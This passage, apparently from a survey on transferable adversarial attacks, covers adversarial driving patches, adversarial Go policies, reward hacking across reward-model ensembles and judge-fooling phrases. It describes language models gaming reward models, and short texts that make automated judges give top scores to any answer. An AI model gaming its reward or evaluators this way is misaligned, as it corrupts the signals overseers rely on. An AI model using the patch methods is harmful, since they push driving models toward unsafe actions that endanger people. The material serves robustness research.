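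*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) found that many attacks of this kind assume that the source and target have the same or very similar encoders, and transfer poorly when they don't. One reason may be that models rely on different parts of an image. The researchers compared the most important fifth of image patches for the open model LLaVA with the most important fifth for a CLIP encoder. The overlap, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.11, which is what two random choices would give. Regions that matched a caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's important patches, at 0.22, so the researchers concentrate their perturbations in those regions.

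Published results probably overstate how often such attacks work, because researchers have less reason to publish an attack that fails. Older attacks score very low in newer comparisons, which gives some idea of how common failure is. A repeatable success shows that the tested version shared a weakness with the source encoders, but it can't show how many other models have that weakness, especially when their makers don't say which encoders they use.

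### Printed patches and road scenes

A printed patch has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light, but the attacker can change its pixels as much as a printer allows. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* cites two early physical demonstrations. Tom Brown's group fooled image classifiers with printed patterns, and Kevin Eykholt's group fooled traffic-sign recognition with stickers.

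The paper's experiments took place entirely in the driving simulator CARLA, without printed patches. They used three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing with the patch on a bus shelter, and the attack was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the patch was on a motorway billboard, and the attack was meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards a barrier. The search for each patch used only a model's outputs and took about 6,000 queries. It varied the patch's brightness, contrast and position to imitate changing views.

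The table gives the share of video frames at the crossing in which each model recommended the unsafe action:

| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The motorway results were similar, with patches achieving 62% to 74% success on models they weren't made for. The patch made for LeapVAD worked as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD. A single patch made for all three models succeeded in 64% to 70% of frames. Combining the three models' recommendations lowered success by only 8 to 15 percentage points, so the models' errors overlapped heavily.

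Each of these high rates comes from only five runs of 8 to 12 frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike. The comparison runs had no patch, so they don't show how often an ordinary advertisement in the same place would lead to the same recommendations. The paper concludes that differences in design give little protection, and attributes most of the vulnerability to the image encoders. But it describes the encoders of Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based and OmniDrive's as EVA-CLIP, so the three systems may be less independent than their designs suggest.

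In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) used recorded footage of real roads as well as simulated driving. They computed one faint perturbation for each of 14 driving videos and added it digitally to every frame. The average steering error was 29.2° and 25.6° on two models and 3.5° on a third. Each perturbation was universal only across the frames of its own video, and the attack had full access to each model, so the experiment didn't test transfer. On a road, a wrong turn would also change what the camera records next. Because the footage was fixed in advance, the experiment couldn't show whether the car would recover from an error.

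## Cases from reward models, automated judges and game-playing programs

Searches for errors in other learned evaluators, such as value networks, reward models and language models that grade answers, usually work by choosing moves or words rather than adding faint noise. Some happen without an attacker, because training a language model to earn more reward is itself a search for outputs the reward model overrates.

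### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

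Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, or adversary, for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. The input in this case is a board position, and the adversary's moves take the place of a perturbation. There is no small budget, since the adversary may make any legal move, so the best measure of difficulty is how much computation the search takes. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights or gradients. They trained the adversary as follows:

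1. Give the adversary a network with random weights and let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. In the adversary's tree search, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Start with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or allow KataGo more search.

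A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

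Repeating the training against this patched version of KataGo produced an adversary with a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the ring-capturing adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 |
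| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo, and the last two are for the ordinary one. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search made it harder to beat, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning is often 99% until just before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared two positions in which a single stone made the difference between a complete ring and a broken one. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25 but very different in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the activity in those same parts.

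### The same weakness in other Go programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are strong Go programs that other groups trained separately. Without further training, the ring-capturing adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. Even these low rates are evidence of a shared weakness, because a player that loses to amateurs would normally have almost no chance against ELF, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

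The rates probably understate how much the programs share this weakness. An attacker who perturbs an image controls the whole perturbation, but in Go the target's own moves help produce each position. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so other programs repeatedly made moves it had not predicted. A program could therefore misjudge rings as badly as KataGo does but rarely build one against this adversary.

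A person can adapt to such differences. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have used the strategy to beat ELF, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore systematic across positions and programs, although the adversary itself transferred poorly.

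凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can beat top Go programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves. He described the method but did not demonstrate it in a test.

However, a human win doesn't always involve an exploit. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Given the handicap and Shin's skill, his win is much weaker evidence of a blind spot than a win by an adversary that amateurs can beat.

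### What retraining fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from positions with rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Go has been un-solved* reports that the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used 32 visits per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

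Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which they alternately trained it against an adversary and trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Finally, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. New adversaries beat all three:

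| Defended program | New adversary's strategy | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Capturing a ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Capturing a ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
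| Vision transformer | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But finding a new attack still took less computation than training the defended program, with that adversary using less than 5% of its target's training computation and the final-round adversary using 26%.

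After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 visits, but the next adversary found another kind of ring. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one didn't reliably help KataGo against the next.

Wu gives a likely reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Ring positions come in an enormous number of kinds, and self-play rarely produces any of them, so the network has too little data to learn a general rule. Once an adversary finds one or two mistakes, its training does little to make it find more, so training the network on those mistakes leaves many others uncorrected. The earlier retraining experiment had a similar problem with universal perturbations, since a defence against ten directions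 did little to protect against the rest.

The gift adversary exploits a different mistake. KataGo unnecessarily gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so the network may have learned to ignore it. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

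The vision transformer is the best test of whether the weakness comes from convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues trained it only on games it played against itself, so it shared neither KataGo's design nor its training games. At 512 visits, it still lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, and at 65,536 visits it lost 78% to a version that had trained against it. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

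A network that combines the two designs has done better on a narrower test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games played by the original adversary. But the games were fixed in advance, and KataGo's history shows that resistance to known games can disappear when a new adversary trains against the improved program. In the interview *Go Magic's David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that Go programs still have difficulty with circular groups.

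### Reward models with different random seeds

A reward model usually learns to rate a language model's answers from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Developers then use its scores to pick the best of n answers, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, both methods will favour that kind. This is called reward hacking.

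A reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, and the search can change the whole answer. The closest thing to a perturbation budget is a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original language model. Choosing the best of n answers moves the distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 when n is 64. Reinforcement learning typically moves it much farther.

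Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models have to differ before they stop sharing errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time, producing 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding false claims.

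The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They agreed much less about answers that one of them had selected for a high score. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining seed gave its chosen answers higher scores than models with other pretraining seeds did. This gap persisted in larger models.

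The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five and used their average score to select Reddit summaries. A larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original language model, and preferred the selected summary in these shares of cases:

| Evaluator used for selection | Selected summary preferred |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
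| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Different pretraining seeds probably help because preference data don't determine how to score unusual answers. Many scoring rules fit the data equally well, and the one a model learns depends on the features it acquired in pretraining. Models with the same pretraining are therefore likely to misjudge the same unusual answers, even if their fine-tuning differs. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this can also affect tests in which two reward models learn from separate halves of the preference data. If both started from models trained on the same text, their agreement may hide reward hacking.

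A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus three independent errors, all normally distributed with variance 1. One error is common to all reward models, one is common to models with the same pretraining seed, and one is specific to each model. If we choose the highest-scoring answer from a large set, the expected gain in quality, as a fraction of the gain from choosing by true quality, is 1 divided by the square root of the score's total variance:

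| Evaluator | Variance of the score | Fraction of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 4 | 50% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 3.2 | 56% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 2.4 | 65% |
| Unlimited pretraining seeds | 2 | 71% |

Five models with different pretraining seeds average out most of the second and third errors. No number of models removes the first.

### Errors that every reward model shares

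In reinforcement learning, too, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than the others but still led to reward hacking. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% of answers were lists, as they were with three of its five members. An ensemble that averages scores can therefore reward a feature that only some of its members reward strongly.

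On the other two tasks, the errors were more uniform. With the ensemble, summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied much more of the original text. People had only slightly preferred length and copying, but training greatly exaggerated both preferences. With the reward for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded this strategy, and on this task it made little difference which seeds varied.

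Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members tend to disagree about borderline cases, which gives a useful warning. Reinforcement learning can move answers far from the training data, to a region where all the members extend the same trend without any warning, so a penalty for disagreement can't catch the mistakes they share. The researchers tried subtracting such a penalty, taking the median, and taking the lowest score, but these usually did no better than the average.

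*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result. A growing ensemble of reward models leads to the same language model as the true reward would, provided the reward models' errors average out to zero. If the reward models share a bias, the ensemble instead converges to the language model that is best according to the biased average. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if developers can build reward models whose errors are independent enough.

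### Automated judges

Researchers often use another learned model to judge whether training has improved a language model, and this judge can share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges. One was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen those data and was instructed to choose the better answer.

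Ensembles scored better than single reward models with both judges. But PaLM 2's preference for the trained models' answers fell as their KL divergence grew, which revealed more reward hacking. The scores from the judge trained on the same preferences evidently missed some of the damage. In the calculation above, if a judge's only error were the one common to all models, the measured gain in quality would be twice the true gain, because selection raises that error as much as it raises quality.

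Other researchers have looked for short, fixed texts that mislead a judge about many different answers, similar to the trigger phrases that work on other language models. The input is the question and answer, and the perturbation budget is the length of the added text. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found such phrases using one model and tested them on others. The phrases transferred, and in some cases a judge gave the highest score regardless of the answer. Judges that compared two answers were much harder to mislead than those that scored each answer separately.

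Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a correct solution. Many models accepted certain nearly empty responses across several data sets and forms of instructions. Training a judge on similar responses marked as wrong made it much more robust to them. KataGo's comparable first defence stopped the known adversary but not later ones, so a new search for responses that fool the retrained judge would be a stricter test.

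An attack that transfers between judges from different developers is stronger evidence of a general weakness than one that transfers between two versions of the same judge trained with different random seeds. But developers often train their language models on overlapping text, so even judges from different developers aren't fully independent.

### Visual agents and their critics

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked an evaluator with methods much closer to those used on image classifiers. Their target was DreamerV3, an agent that controls a simulated body or plays a game from images. It combines what it has seen into an internal state, which it uses to choose actions. A component called the critic estimates the agent's future reward.

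The input is one frame of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and the l-infinity budget is 24 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack, also called CIVA, has two stages:

1. Run the agent normally and compute a perturbation for each of 600 frames that lowers the critic's estimate. Stack the perturbations in a matrix and keep its top 32 singular vectors.
2. During a new run, search for a perturbation of each frame within the 32-dimensional subspace. Average it with the previous frame's perturbation so that the pattern changes smoothly.

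The researchers compared CIVA with five other attacks. One, UAP-RL, added the same universal perturbation to every frame. These are the percentages by which the two attacks reduced the agent's reward:

| Task | CIVA | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Making a simulated figure walk | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| Playing the video game Pong | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Surviving in the game Crafter | 29.7% | 29.7% |

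On two of the three tasks, one fixed pattern did about as much damage as an attack that adapted to each frame. The small difference on the walking task could be due to chance, since each figure is an average over five runs. In Pong, the best perturbation may depend more on where the ball and paddles are.

On the walking task, the researchers also replaced the 32 directions taken from the critic with random ones, and the loss of reward fell from 26.1% to 6.9%, so much of the loss depended on using the critic's directions. When they instead computed the directions and perturbations from the agent's prediction of immediate reward, the loss was only 4.8%, so a direction that changes a prediction doesn't necessarily change the agent's behaviour enough to reduce its reward much.

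A search over all the pixels reduced reward by only 12.6%, which is surprising because it could have found any perturbation in the smaller subspace. CIVA reduced reward by 26.8% even without smoothing, so smoothing doesn't explain the difference. Keeping only directions that recur across frames may have removed quirks of single frames that had no lasting effect. The full search may also have used less of its budget, since its perturbed frames looked much more like the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.71 for CIVA.

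The top 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the squared length of the collected perturbations. The researchers attribute this partly to the agent's compact internal state and partly to the similarity of neighbouring frames. The frames all came from one agent doing one task, so they have much more in common than the assorted photographs in the experiments on boundary normals. CIVA is evidence of a weakness that recurs across an agent's frames, but the researchers didn't test whether the directions transfer to a separately trained agent.

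### Exploits that stayed with one evaluator

Different versions of the same program can have different weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may not work on another. While training their adversary, Wang and colleagues tested it against three versions of KataGo from different stages of the program's training. An adversary that had learned to beat the earliest version did poorly against the two later ones. An adversary that beat the latest version also did well against the middle one, but not against the earliest.

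The trick of making KataGo pass was also narrow in some ways. It worked almost every time against KataGo without search, but it won only 15% of games when KataGo searched with just eight visits per move. That rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. A simple rule then stopped the trick completely. Ring positions vary too much for such a simple fix.

Reward models also make individual errors, which ensembles can reduce. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a reward model that gave a positive score to an off-topic answer, while the ensemble's combined score was less misleading. Reward models also often disagree about which of 16 answers is best, which shows that much of what a search finds depends on the particular reward model.

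Whether an exploit counts as systematic can depend on how broadly we describe it. A particular ring may defeat one version of KataGo and fail against the next, while the general strategy of capturing rings works on every version tested and on other programs. Testing only the exact exploit on a second evaluator would miss this shared weakness. A better test is to run a new search against the second evaluator and see whether it finds the same kind of error.

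### How these cases differ from pixel noise

Most of the theory about image perturbations assumes a small perturbation budget. If an input moves only slightly, a flat or gently curved decision boundary is a reasonable approximation, and it makes sense to ask whether two models share a vulnerable direction. CIVA fits this description, but attacks on Go programs and reward hacking don't. An adversary can take a game to positions that almost never appeared in KataGo's training, and reinforcement learning can change every word of an answer. These attacks are more like a visible patch than faint noise, and the evaluators share an error about a type of input rather than a vulnerable direction.

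A KL limit restricts how far the whole distribution of answers can move, but it doesn't restore the small perturbation budget, because a single answer can still be completely different from the one it replaces. For example, best-of-n selection with a small n moves the distribution only slightly, yet it may choose an answer that has few words in common with the others.

Game moves and words are discrete, so an attacker can't make a successful one 20% larger to help it transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues could with their perturbations. The attacker has to try whole moves or words, and a single one can change the result. In Go, for example, one stone can decide whether a ring of stones is complete. An exploit that fails on a second evaluator may need a different sequence of moves or words.

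It can also be harder to tell whether the evaluator is wrong. Researchers assume that faint noise doesn't change an image's correct label, and the rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule determines how good a summary is. A longer summary may be better, up to a point, so researchers need people or another model to judge it, and another model may make the same error as the evaluator.

"Separately trained" means different things in these cases. The T5 reward models had the same design, the same preference data and pretraining text from the same collection, so a shared error could come from any of these. The Go programs each generated their own games, so a common set of training examples cannot be the only cause. However, their training methods were similar and probably left out the same kinds of position. For image classifiers, the best-supported explanation of transfer is that models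 learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. The Go results suggest another possible cause, that different training runs can miss the same kinds of input.
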